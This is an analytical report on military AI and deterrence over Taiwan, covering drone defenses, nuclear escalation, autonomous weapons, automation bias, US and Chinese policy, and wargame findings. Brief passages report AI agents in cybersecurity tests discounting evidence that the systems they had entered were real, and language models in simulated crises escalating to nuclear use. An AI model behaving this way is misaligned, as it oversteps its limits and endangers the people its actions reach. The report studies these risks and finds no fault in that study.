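According to the study, AI will probably leave the balance between central and local command largely unchanged, because front-line units will still know things that headquarters does not. A continuing role for local command could suit Taiwanese units cut off by Chinese jamming, if they have trained to act alone. It suits the PLA less, because China's leaders distrust their commanders. In cyber warfare, AI could eventually help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws, although an AI system that guards a network is also a new target.

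AI does not necessarily favor defense everywhere. Near Taiwan, cheap drones would hurt whichever side had to move in the open. In an invasion that would be China, but in a blockade it would be the ships supplying Taiwan, which imports nearly all its energy. China could threaten those ships with drones and mines without landing troops.

### How Taiwan could stop a stronger force

Pettyjohn and Campbell propose that Taiwan buy tens of thousands of drones and use them alongside mines, missiles and artillery. During the opening missile barrage, Taiwan's forces would hide, move and wait for the fleet. They would not try to shoot down most of the missiles, which would soon overwhelm their defenses. Long-range aerial drones, drone boats and underwater drones would attack the fleet between 80 and 40 kilometers offshore. Closer in, mines would slow the landing craft and steer them toward more drones.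 Short-range drones would attack ships over the last 5 kilometers.

The plan does not require Taiwan to have better AI than China. Jamming would probably cut radio links, so many of the drones would operate without human control, following preset routes and attacking any ship they found. An underwater drone could let a few ships pass before exploding to improve its odds of hitting something valuable. Chinese AI would have less to disrupt because such simple weapons need neither a data link nor the ability to recognize a particular ship.

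Cheap drones alone would not be enough. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles could damage ten ships, but without the missiles the drones would hit only two or three. Much of the drones' value comes from making Chinese ships use up interceptors. China has more than 140 major warships, so Taiwan would need many raids. Attacking any ship in range also wastes weapons. If one vessel in six carried troops, a raid that hit ten at random would hit fewer than two troopships on average.

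Still, fairly small losses could ruin an invasion, because the same ships have to cross again and again. Suppose China could carry 19,000 troops per trip and needed 100,000 ashore. If it lost a fifth of its remaining ships on the way in each time, it could never land more than 76,000. If it lost a tenth, it would pass 100,000 on the ninth trip. A Chinese AI system that halved the losses, perhaps by telling missiles from decoys, could therefore let China land enough troops, though slowly. Extra ferries would help China too.

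Taiwan has not built this defense. It is spending $16 billion on eight submarines, enough to buy 160,000 drones at $100,000 each. Its drone makers have high costs because they avoid Chinese parts, and its armed forces lack enough people, enough training and a clear plan for using what they buy. Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that Taiwan's current approach would deter China even without a Chinese lead in AI.

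### Would a limited war stay limited?

If China thought it could win a conventional war, it would still have to consider whether the war might turn nuclear. The stability–instability paradox, which the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1961, suggests that a nuclear stalemate could make a conventional war look safer. In the usual reading, both sides believe that neither will use nuclear weapons, so they feel free to fight without them.

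Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, rejects this reading in favor of a model of brinkmanship, in which a state starts or escalates a small conflict because the shared danger of losing control may frighten the other side into concessions. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In this model, even a small war carries some risk of nuclear use that neither government can remove. Better technology may not help. Johnson borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster.

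Johnson illustrates the argument with two fictional wars set in 2030. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel at 6:30 in the morning. An American AI adviser detects Chinese missile launchers moving and recommends a show of force, so Washington sends a bomber. A Chinese AI adviser interprets the American activity as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders agree at 7:50. Five minutes later, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and the exchange that follows kills millions. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, and people approve the decisive steps but have little time to question the advice.

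The other war begins with a Chinese invasion. A group of Chinese drones, out of contact with its controllers, autonomously attacks and disables an American aircraft carrier. The United States responds with a conventional strike on Yulin, a naval base on Hainan Island where China bases its missile submarines. Beijing interprets this as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. It hits American bases in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii as a warning.

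The stories describe how a war could escape control, but they can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Johnson wrote them to illustrate unintended nuclear use, and he acknowledges that such scenarios are impossible to falsify. At several points in the stories, a cautious leader could have waited. Both countries have advanced AI in each story, so the stories don't depend on a Chinese lead.

History offers only weak support for the usual reading, because there are so few cases. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in 2025, when they used drones and missiles against each other, and neither conflict went nuclear. But if every such conflict had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still be an 82 percent chance that none of ten conflicts went nuclear. Johnson also objects that scholars have relied too heavily on India and Pakistan and on the Cold War.

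Johnson's argument is more convincing as a warning against complete confidence than as a forecast. If it is right, a war over Taiwan would be more dangerous, but that danger might help deter China. A government that expected to win every conventional battle could still hold back if it could not be sure the war would stay conventional.

### What a weaker United States might do

Washington could try to use that danger by threatening nuclear escalation sooner. It did so in Europe in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had more troops and President Eisenhower refused to pay for an equally large force (CNAS, 2019). NATO instead planned to use nuclear weapons early in a major war, and the United States eventually kept about 7,000 of them in Europe. The threat became harder to believe once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", which relied more on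 conventional defense but kept the option of using nuclear weapons first.

In the earlier example, a Chinese lead left Beijing with an expected gain of 20 from invading. If a nuclear war would cost China 1,000, a 2 percent chance of nuclear war would cancel that gain. The American nuclear threat would not have to be very credible, but China's leaders would have to find it more credible than they do under current American policy. NATO had a treaty and hundreds of thousands of American troops in the path of an attack. Taiwan has neither, so a president might struggle to persuade Beijing that the United States would risk its own cities for the island. Steps that made the threat more believable, such as moving nuclear weapons closer to China, would also make an accident or misreading more dangerous.

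Dispersing forces would carry less nuclear risk. The United States is rebuilding airfields on Pacific islands, which would give China more targets to watch. But forces that move back to survive may arrive too late. General Eric Smith, the commandant of the Marine Corps, has warned that Guam is too far away to deter an attack, according to CEIAS's *US Shifts Priority to Indo-Pacific’s Second Island Chain*. Small units hidden within the first island chain would be closer, but they would be harder to supply and would need permission from their host countries to fight.

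The United States could also promise less. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, proposes withdrawing to the second island chain, which includes Guam, and ending security commitments in the first island chain. She argues that American interests there are limited. Blane and Rose reply that withdrawal would risk war, economic upheaval and Chinese domination of the region.

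A Chinese lead would strengthen Kavanagh's case by making the first island chain harder to defend, though the region would be no less valuable to the United States. Blane and Rose's history is also selective. In 1940 and 1941 the United States moved its Pacific fleet to Hawaii and reinforced the Philippines, and Japan attacked both.

### How allies might respond

America's allies are already preparing for a less reliable United States. Japan has dropped its long-standing limits on arms exports and is moving to join South Korea as a regional supplier. Australia has signed a mutual defense pact with Fiji. Kavanagh links the allies' efforts to band together to uncertainty about President Trump's commitment to Asia. A clear Chinese lead in AI would add doubts about whether American forces could win, even if the president wanted to help.

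Japan and South Korea could buy more missiles and drones, share intelligence with each other, or ask for a larger say in American nuclear planning. They could also move closer to Beijing, for example by refusing to let American aircraft use their bases in a war over Taiwan. That would badly weaken denial, since the United States has few other large bases nearby.

Some American allies might want their own nuclear weapons. France tested its own bomb in 1960, and the next year President Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Officials in Seoul or Tokyo could ask the same about their own cities. South Korea pursued a bomb in the 1970s until American pressure stopped it, and in recent polls about 70 percent of South Koreans have supported having one. Japan has a strong tradition against nuclear weapons, but it has advanced rockets and several tons of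 plutonium from civilian reactors.

Taiwan would have the strongest motive to build nuclear weapons but would be in the worst position to do so. The United States forced it to abandon a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s, and China has said that a Taiwanese bomb could be a reason to attack. Beijing would therefore have reason to strike before the weapon was ready. A Chinese lead in AI would make the program harder to conceal and a small arsenal easier to find. South Korea and Japan would have more room to hide weapons and would still have American protection while they built them, unless Washington withdrew it in protest. More drones and mines would protect Taiwan sooner, with less risk of provoking an attack.

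### How an attack on command systems could turn a war nuclear

Some military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap analysts call entanglement. American infrared satellites watch for nuclear missile launches but also help defend ships and bases from conventional missiles, so China would have a purely conventional reason to blind them. The United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might consider a nuclear response to attacks on its warning and command systems.

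Chinese forces have the same problem. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead and reach Guam. American forces defending Guam would want to destroy DF-26 launchers and the command posts that control them. Chinese leaders might see their nuclear force shrinking and conclude that a counterforce attack had begun, as they do after the strike on Yulin in Johnson's story.

A simple calculation shows how an attack on a shared satellite could change an American estimate. Say that American leaders see a 5 percent chance that China is about to launch a nuclear attack. They believe that China would certainly blind the satellite before a nuclear attack, and that there is a 20 percent chance it would do so in a conventional war. If the satellite goes dark, the chance of a nuclear attack rises to

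0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21 percent.

That would be just enough to make a state with a first-strike threshold of 20 percent attack, even though a conventional explanation would still be by far the most likely. Separate satellites for nuclear warning would reduce the danger, because China would have little reason to attack them in a conventional war. If it did attack one, however, it would cause much more alarm.

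AI could make such attacks more common. A program built to find the most important links in an enemy's network might rank shared satellites and command posts near the top because so much depends on them. *AI and Strategic Stability* (Freymann 2026) identifies command and control, cyber operations and intelligence as areas where AI creates new threats to stability. Programmers could give the system a list of targets to avoid, but they would have to know which satellites and command posts served nuclear forces. Each government has a reason to keep that secret, since an enemy could use the information to destroy its nuclear command system.

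## What happens in a crisis when humans are out of the loop?

If nobody could intervene, a false alarm between American and Chinese autonomous forces could grow into a battle within minutes, before either government understood what had started it. Handing decisions to machines could make a threat more believable, because no leader could lose their nerve. But it would also be harder to convince an opponent that backing down would keep it safe. Neither country's public policy clearly rules out such weapons, although both armed forces have good reasons to keep people in charge of the biggest decisions.

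### From first contact to open battle

During a crisis, two groups of uncrewed boats, one American and one Chinese, might patrol east of Taiwan, each running software that lets it defend itself.

The encounter begins when an American boat's radar detects six Chinese drones 20 kilometers away, closing at 100 meters a second. They could arrive in just over three minutes. On a crewed ship, the captain could use that time to radio a warning, turn away, or look at the drones through a camera.

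Within a second, the boat's software begins classifying the drones by comparing their speed, shape and radio signals with examples from its training. The drones have come only to take photographs, but they are flying as attack drones would, and the software rates an attack 70 percent likely. A sailor might remember that Chinese drones made the same pass yesterday.

The program's threshold for firing is 60 percent, so it launches interceptors. People usually get looser instructions. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a commander can tell a person to use force in self-defense but not to start a war. The person will try to work out what that means in practice. Scharre is not confident that AI systems would understand the consequences the same way.

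The Chinese boats' software correctly detects that the Americans have opened fire and shoots back. The other American boats receive the data and join in. Within a few minutes, most of the boats on both sides are sinking, while officers ashore are still trying to understand the first alert. Neither program has malfunctioned. Each government has a recording of the other side shooting, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that it is hard to convince a rival that an incident was accidental when software is involved.

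Even rare mistakes by military software could happen often enough to matter. Suppose the software mistakes a harmless approach for an attack once in 10,000 times, and the two forces approach each other 200 times a day. It would raise a false alarm about every 50 days. If a person caught nine out of ten of these mistakes, there would be one about every 500 days.

Whether the shooting dies down depends on how the two sides' programs interact. Suppose the American software replies with 10 percent less force than it has just faced, which sounds cautious, and the Chinese software replies with 30 percent more. Each full round multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so after 15 rounds it is more than ten times as great. If each reply takes ten seconds, those 15 rounds take five minutes. If people take an hour over each reply, the same rounds take more than a day. American testers could not discover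 this escalation by studying only their own software, because it results from both programs together.

In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a book about flies on Amazon to more than $23 million before anyone stepped in. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the other kept its price about 27 percent above the first's.

### What stopped the 2010 flash crash

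Scharre worries about a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can control. He compares the danger to the stock market, where trading programs react in milliseconds. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. An investment firm had begun a large automated sale of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. According to a report by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

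An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Regulators later added circuit breakers that halt trading in a single stock when its price moves too fast.

A five-second pause was enough because the exchange could stop every trader at once. Nobody can do that to both sides in a war, and Scharre sees no good way to call a timeout. If the American boats stopped firing on their own, they would be exposed to attack by Chinese boats that kept firing. The stock exchanges also canceled many of the most absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

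The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. Trading programs can pass the same contracts back and forth all day, but a boat runs out of missiles, so a clash between two small patrols might end on its own. The danger would be much greater if the patrols' software could call on missile batteries and aircraft elsewhere. Limiting how many weapons one program can command would therefore reduce the harm from a mistake.

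Each side could also build its own circuit breaker, such as a rule that a boat must stop firing after ten shots until a person lets it continue. An opponent who learned of the rule would send more drones than the boat could shoot before it had to stop. A navy would therefore want to keep the limit secret, but then the limit wouldn't calm the other side.

### A threat that nobody can withdraw

Schelling argued that giving up the power to back down can be an advantage in a confrontation. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window leaves the other driver to decide whether they crash. Autonomous weapons could give a similar advantage to a president whose threats Beijing doubts.

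The earlier condition for deterrence was (p − q) × C > G, where p is the chance of punishment if the opponent acts, q is the chance if it holds back, C is the harm from punishment, and G is the gain from acting. Suppose an invasion of Taiwan is worth 40 to Beijing and the harm from American punishment would be 100. Beijing thinks a president would carry out the threat only 40 percent of the time, and it puts q at 5 percent. The left side is 35, so deterrence fails. If the president hands the decision to autonomous drones and p rises to 90 percent while q stays the same, the left side becomes 85 and deterrence works.

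But now suppose Beijing also fears that the drones will attack by mistake, or will keep attacking after Chinese ships turn back. If q rises to 60 percent, the left side falls to 30. The threat is more believable than it was under the president, but it no longer deters. In general, delegation helps only when it raises p by more than it raises q. Researchers have begun to test automated threats in experiments.

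Lonergan finds the same tension in speed. Fast punishment is harder to block, which makes it more credible, but it may also arrive too quickly for anyone to stop it once the opponent gives in. Uncertainty about whether the weapons can be recalled is enough to undermine reassurance. The added credibility is harder to gain, because the opponent has to believe that secret software will act without further orders.

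A government would also be tempted to cheat. Washington would be safest if it announced that nobody could recall its drones while secretly keeping a way to do it. Beijing would suspect this, so p would rise less than Washington hoped. If American officials proved that they could not recall the drones, they would give up their own protection against a mistake.

Some autonomous weapons avoid most of this problem. A minefield works without anyone deciding to fire, and an opponent can stay safe by keeping out of it. Drones that attack only ships within 40 kilometers of Taiwan's coast would work similarly if Beijing knew about the limit and trusted the software to respect it. Drones that roam the western Pacific looking for Chinese warships offer no such assurance. Letting machines decide when to fire therefore suits the defense of a fixed line better than a mobile campaign, so it suits Taiwan's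 own defenses better than an American fleet that has to fight its way in.

### What a lost drone signals

Losing a crew can pull a government deeper into a conflict in a way that losing a machine usually does not. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. When Iran shot down a two-person F-15E in April 2026, the rescue effort involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

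An opponent could therefore take the use of drones as a sign of low resolve. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that Washington would fight over some disputed waters. If Washington would fight, it would send a crewed ship 80 percent of the time, and if it wouldn't, only 20 percent. Beijing should then raise its estimate to 80 percent if a crewed ship appears. If Washington is equally likely to send a drone in either case, the arrival of a drone should leave the estimate at 50 percent.

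The same losses could also look like high resolve. A government that loses fifty drones and sends fifty more is clearly willing to continue, and the lost drones cause no deaths among its own people that could turn the public against it. An opponent that had hoped to wear it down through casualties would have to reconsider.

The two governments could easily interpret the loss of a drone differently, and both interpretations would be reasonable. China can build small drones cheaply and in large numbers, so Washington might dismiss a loss as unimportant when Beijing meant it as a serious warning. With no human in the loop, Beijing might also have meant nothing by the loss, because software chose where the drone went.

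### When people overruled machines and when they did not

The best-known case of a person correctly distrusting a machine's warning took place near Moscow in September 1983. A Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system's satellites were new and might not work properly, and he thought an American first strike would use far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected no missiles. He correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, though he later said he had thought the odds of a false alarm were about even.

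Petrov relied on knowledge that the warning system lacked. A modern language model might do better than the Soviet computers, since it can also reason about why anyone would attack with only five missiles. But the ability to reason does not guarantee that a model will doubt what it has been told. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that the outside systems they had entered were real (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

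During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the mistake that Petrov avoided, acting on false alarms. They shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Laboratory research suggests this was more than bad luck. Linda Skitka and colleagues, whose work Horowitz cites, asked people to monitor a system either alone or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The people without the aid did better. Those with it missed events it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

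Automation bias weakens the case for simply putting a person back in the loop. If the person watching the boats trusted the software too much and caught only two out of ten false alarms, one would get through about every 63 days instead of every 500.

The 2026 war with Iran may provide another example. Palantir's targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

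The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Until it does, the Minab strike is weaker evidence than the Patriot deaths, because an out-of-date target list can kill people without any AI. The pace of targeting is a problem whatever caused the strike, because few staffs could properly check a new target every minute and a half, even if an officer formally approved each one.

### Would the leader or the follower trust its machines too much?

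Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. In the first, people are overconfident and automation bias is at its worst. In the second, which he calls the trust gap, accidents and disappointments have made people too skeptical, even though the technology has improved. In the third, calibration, people have learned from experience to expect what the technology can actually do.

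His example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already good enough. This preference probably hurt their army. But a little distrust can be useful, because operators who remain slightly suspicious of a good missile-warning program are more likely to catch its rare mistakes.

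The side that leads in military AI would have more systems in service but would not necessarily reach calibration first, because that takes experience in conditions that resemble war. China could gain its lead through fast adoption and mass production without fighting anyone, and its commanders would then know mainly how their drones had performed in exercises. Research by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it. Even with the lead, the PLA could well still be in the first stage when a crisis came.

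China's political system could add to that confidence. Horowitz argues that autocratic governments often distrust their own soldiers, so robots run by a few loyal people may appeal to them. Democratic governments have less of this motive. But he also thinks rulers who want to centralize the use of force may dislike delegating it to a machine.

The United States, as the follower, might be in two stages at once. American officers have used AI in a real war, and they may have learned caution from Minab. Losing a string of exercises would make them distrust their own systems even more. They might also overrate the Chinese systems that had beaten them and rush new weapons into service to keep up. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious reliability problems. Fear of falling behind could have the same effect, and American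 crews would then be using weapons they did not trust against an opponent that was overconfident in its own.

### What American and Chinese policy allows

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development begins and again before they enter service. Weapons must also stay within the time and area their operators intended, and stop or request instructions if they cannot.

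Several kinds of weapons do not need the senior review. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels are also exempt, which would include the American boats in the example above if an officer ashore were watching them. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarizes the section of the 2026 defense law in which Congress addressed notification of these waivers.

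The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on September 3, but no new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system might meet that definition even if an officer could switch off the boats only after the battle.

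The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defense bill with stricter wording. The bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that restores manual control. It would forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The testing office that would check whether the weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

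Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its own rules. It has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Its dispute with Anthropic is some indication of its attitude. The Arms Control Association reports that the company rejected contract changes in early 2026 that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon retaliated.

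In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can teach themselves to go beyond what people expected. China calls weapons acceptable if people can suspend them at any time. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, very few would qualify, and a drone with an off switch would fall outside the definition even if it killed its target before anyone could reach the switch.

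China's wording depends on whether anyone can stop the weapon, and the American wording depends on what counts as "appropriate", so both governments can say they insist on human control while fielding weapons that outpace it. Lonergan notes that the two countries have struggled to agree on what human control means for such weapons. Without an agreed meaning, neither government can judge from the other's promises how the other's weapons would behave in a crisis.

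### Would commanders hand over this much control?

Horowitz makes a strong case that leaders and militaries would not take humans out of the loop. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want weapons that work, which is hard to establish for AI that has never faced a real enemy. Scharre hears similar skepticism from American officers. Navy ships have had automatic modes for missile defense since at least the 1980s, and crews have rarely used them in combat.

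This argument is most convincing for nuclear weapons, where a mistake could destroy the country that made it and where Washington and Beijing agreed in 2024 to keep people in control. It is weaker for cheap drones. CSIS reports that a single small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs a crew of three to six people, and that most drones become useless once jamming cuts their link to the operator. An army can use thousands of them under heavy jamming only if it lets them act alone. CSIS adds that no one has yet fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, although Russia has come closest.

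Speed creates the other pressure. Suppose two fleets of 100 drones meet, and each shot has a 50 percent chance of destroying an opposing drone. One fleet waits for human approval, so the other always fires first. The faster fleet destroys 50 drones, loses 25 to the survivors, and goes on to win with about 69 left. Even if firing faster cut its accuracy to 35 percent, it would still win with about 26 left.

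Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Scharre quotes, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. In one example, a fleet that kept people in the loop would lose to a faster opponent that shot much less accurately. Commanders who strongly preferred human control might still give it up after losing a few exercises that way.

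The United States is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command partly operational by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Humans could still control a larger drone force, but it would be harder to supervise.

Commanders will probably keep control of decisions to start a war or use nuclear weapons, and give it up first in missile defense and over drones that have lost contact. They could regard both as sensible exceptions. But the battle between the two groups of boats required only two defensive systems, each free to fire when it detected an apparent attack.

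## What have wargames and experiments found?

No published study appears to have tested a Chinese lead, partial knowledge and fully autonomous forces together, but several have tested parts of this scenario. In wargames, players have usually kept AI weapons under human control. In one game, players struck harder when they did not know how good the rival's AI was. Threats of automatic nuclear launch made some British respondents more willing to back down. Language models playing national leaders have often used nuclear weapons, but how often depends heavily on how researchers set up the game.

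### Would people let the weapons decide?

A wargame puts people in the roles of leaders or commanders and gives them a crisis to manage. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an early one about autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they changed the settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then caused unintended escalation. In a real crisis, an opponent that could not see the settings might miss such a signal.

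The RAND team concluded that how a conflict escalates might depend on how each side mixes human and machine decisions. It expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crews with machines may not look like a weaker commitment. These results come from a single game, so they are best treated as ideas to test.

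Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a much larger game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which many small Chinese militia boats were near an American carrier group close to the Taiwan Strait. Each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Whatever the team recommended, the president used the weapon, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The team then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

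China's attitude affected the teams' responses, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on their advice. Experts may pay too little attention to whether an AI weapon works. But the sample was too small to rule out a fairly large effect from accuracy or training. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, a standard test would reliably detect only a very large change, such as a rise from 30 to 70 percent in the share of teams choosing a given action.

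In autumn 2025, Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a similar game from the Chinese side. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a vice chair of the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA. A Chinese naval commander wanted to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defenses of every ship in the region and open fire by itself. It had been right 95 percent of the time in tests. Keating's team turned it on but required human approval before it fired. A few days later it malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of the crew. American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and China and the United States were soon close to war.

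All the groups in this game kept a human in the loop, however bad the crisis became. That supports Horowitz's view that leaders dislike giving up control. But the players were Washington policy specialists, and Chinese commanders might choose differently, especially if they were losing ships to weapons that fired without human approval.

The malfunction was scripted into the game, so it is not evidence that real systems would fail this way. Even so, China's leaders would struggle to prove to Washington that they had required human approval for every shot.

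### Not knowing the rival's AI

The most direct test of partial knowledge is the 2023 CSIS game, in which only one of two groups of experts knew the extent of the rival's AI. In the opening round, before any shooting, both groups applied similar pressure overall. The uninformed players tried harder to reach the rival through diplomacy, but they also made more medium-strength moves to test its reaction. Medium-strength moves made up 60 percent of their choices, compared with 36 percent in the informed group.

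The groups differed more clearly in the third round, after the rival had used conventional weapons against air bases, early-warning radars and satellites. The informed players answered with limited strikes. The uninformed players wanted a stronger conventional attack, which they hoped would keep the war from growing. Neither group chose a nuclear response, and both gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

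Uncertainty about military AI can make leaders more careful, and the extra diplomacy in the opening round is consistent with this. The third round suggests that uncertainty may make them less careful once a war has started.

That third-round result was the only statistically significant difference among at least six comparisons. If each of six comparisons had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about one in four. CSIS also describes the informed group as facing a rival whose AI was about equal to its own. Those players may have been calmer because they knew they were not behind, so an accurate report of a large Chinese lead might not have had the same effect.

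In their discussions, the uninformed group wanted more reconnaissance to find out how the rival was using AI, but some players worried that the rival would respond by deploying forces. Some also feared that cutting the rival's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on old information. If so, a Chinese attack on American networks could make American decisions worse as well as slower, and worse decisions might not be in China's interest.

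### Games where one side is ahead

Most wargames about one side having a lead have studied leads in something other than military AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game about the race to build advanced AI, in which teams played governments such as those of China and the United States. Teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying AI that could transform the world. A lead in that kind of AI threatens everything a government cares about, while AI-enabled military dominance would threaten less because the weaker side would still have nuclear weapons. The temptation to attack might therefore be weaker too.

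In the Taiwan exercise that Keay and Peters describe, China's advantage in non-strategic nuclear weapons limited its opponent's options, but this effect disappeared if the arsenals were roughly equal. The Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that organized the exercise, later ran AI simulations of the same conflict and found that a limited nuclear war could settle into a fragile balance in which both sides had strong reasons to escalate but also to avoid all-out war.

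A Chinese lead in AI might limit American options in a similar way, but only if American leaders knew about it, and a lead in software is easier to hide than a nuclear arsenal.

### Are automated nuclear threats more believable?

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether a threat becomes more credible when a machine will carry it out. British people were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops there. In one version Putin would make the final decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

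The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants. Compared with those who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the automated system thought Russian nuclear use was 12 percentage points more likely if NATO attacked. They were also more likely to strongly oppose an attack (20 percent, compared with 11 percent).

A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used milder wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision. People again found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat more willing to back down, but this difference was not statistically significant.

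The third experiment involved 117 members of the British Parliament, who each read both versions. They thought nuclear use was about 39 percent likely in either case, but their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an automated system would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

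The first experiment also measured how much people trusted Russia not to attack if NATO held back. They thought a mistaken launch was 13 points more likely with the automated system. So p and q rose by about the same amount in the condition for deterrence, (p − q) × C > G, and automation should not have made the threat more effective. Yet more people wanted to back down. They may have reacted to the overall danger without comparing the risks of the two choices, or they may have expected that backing down would end both the crisis and the risk of an accident.

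In all three experiments, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. Washington and Beijing would rarely have such good information about each other. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that such a claim would be hard to verify, but think a reasonable suspicion might be enough to make a rival consider backing down.

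The effects were modest. In the first experiment, 42 to 47 percent of people supported defying Putin, depending on which version they read. The results also concern nuclear missiles. Drones that attack ships would do far less harm, so fear of an accident might be less likely to make an opponent back down.

### Language models as national leaders

In another experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let five early language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make all the decisions in a simulated crisis. Almost all of them tended to escalate, even to the point of launching nuclear weapons, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*.

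Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same game as their human experts. The oldest, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did. GPT-4 matched people on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models did not behave more like experts. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, the simulated players hardly disagreed. Describing every player as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the team did.

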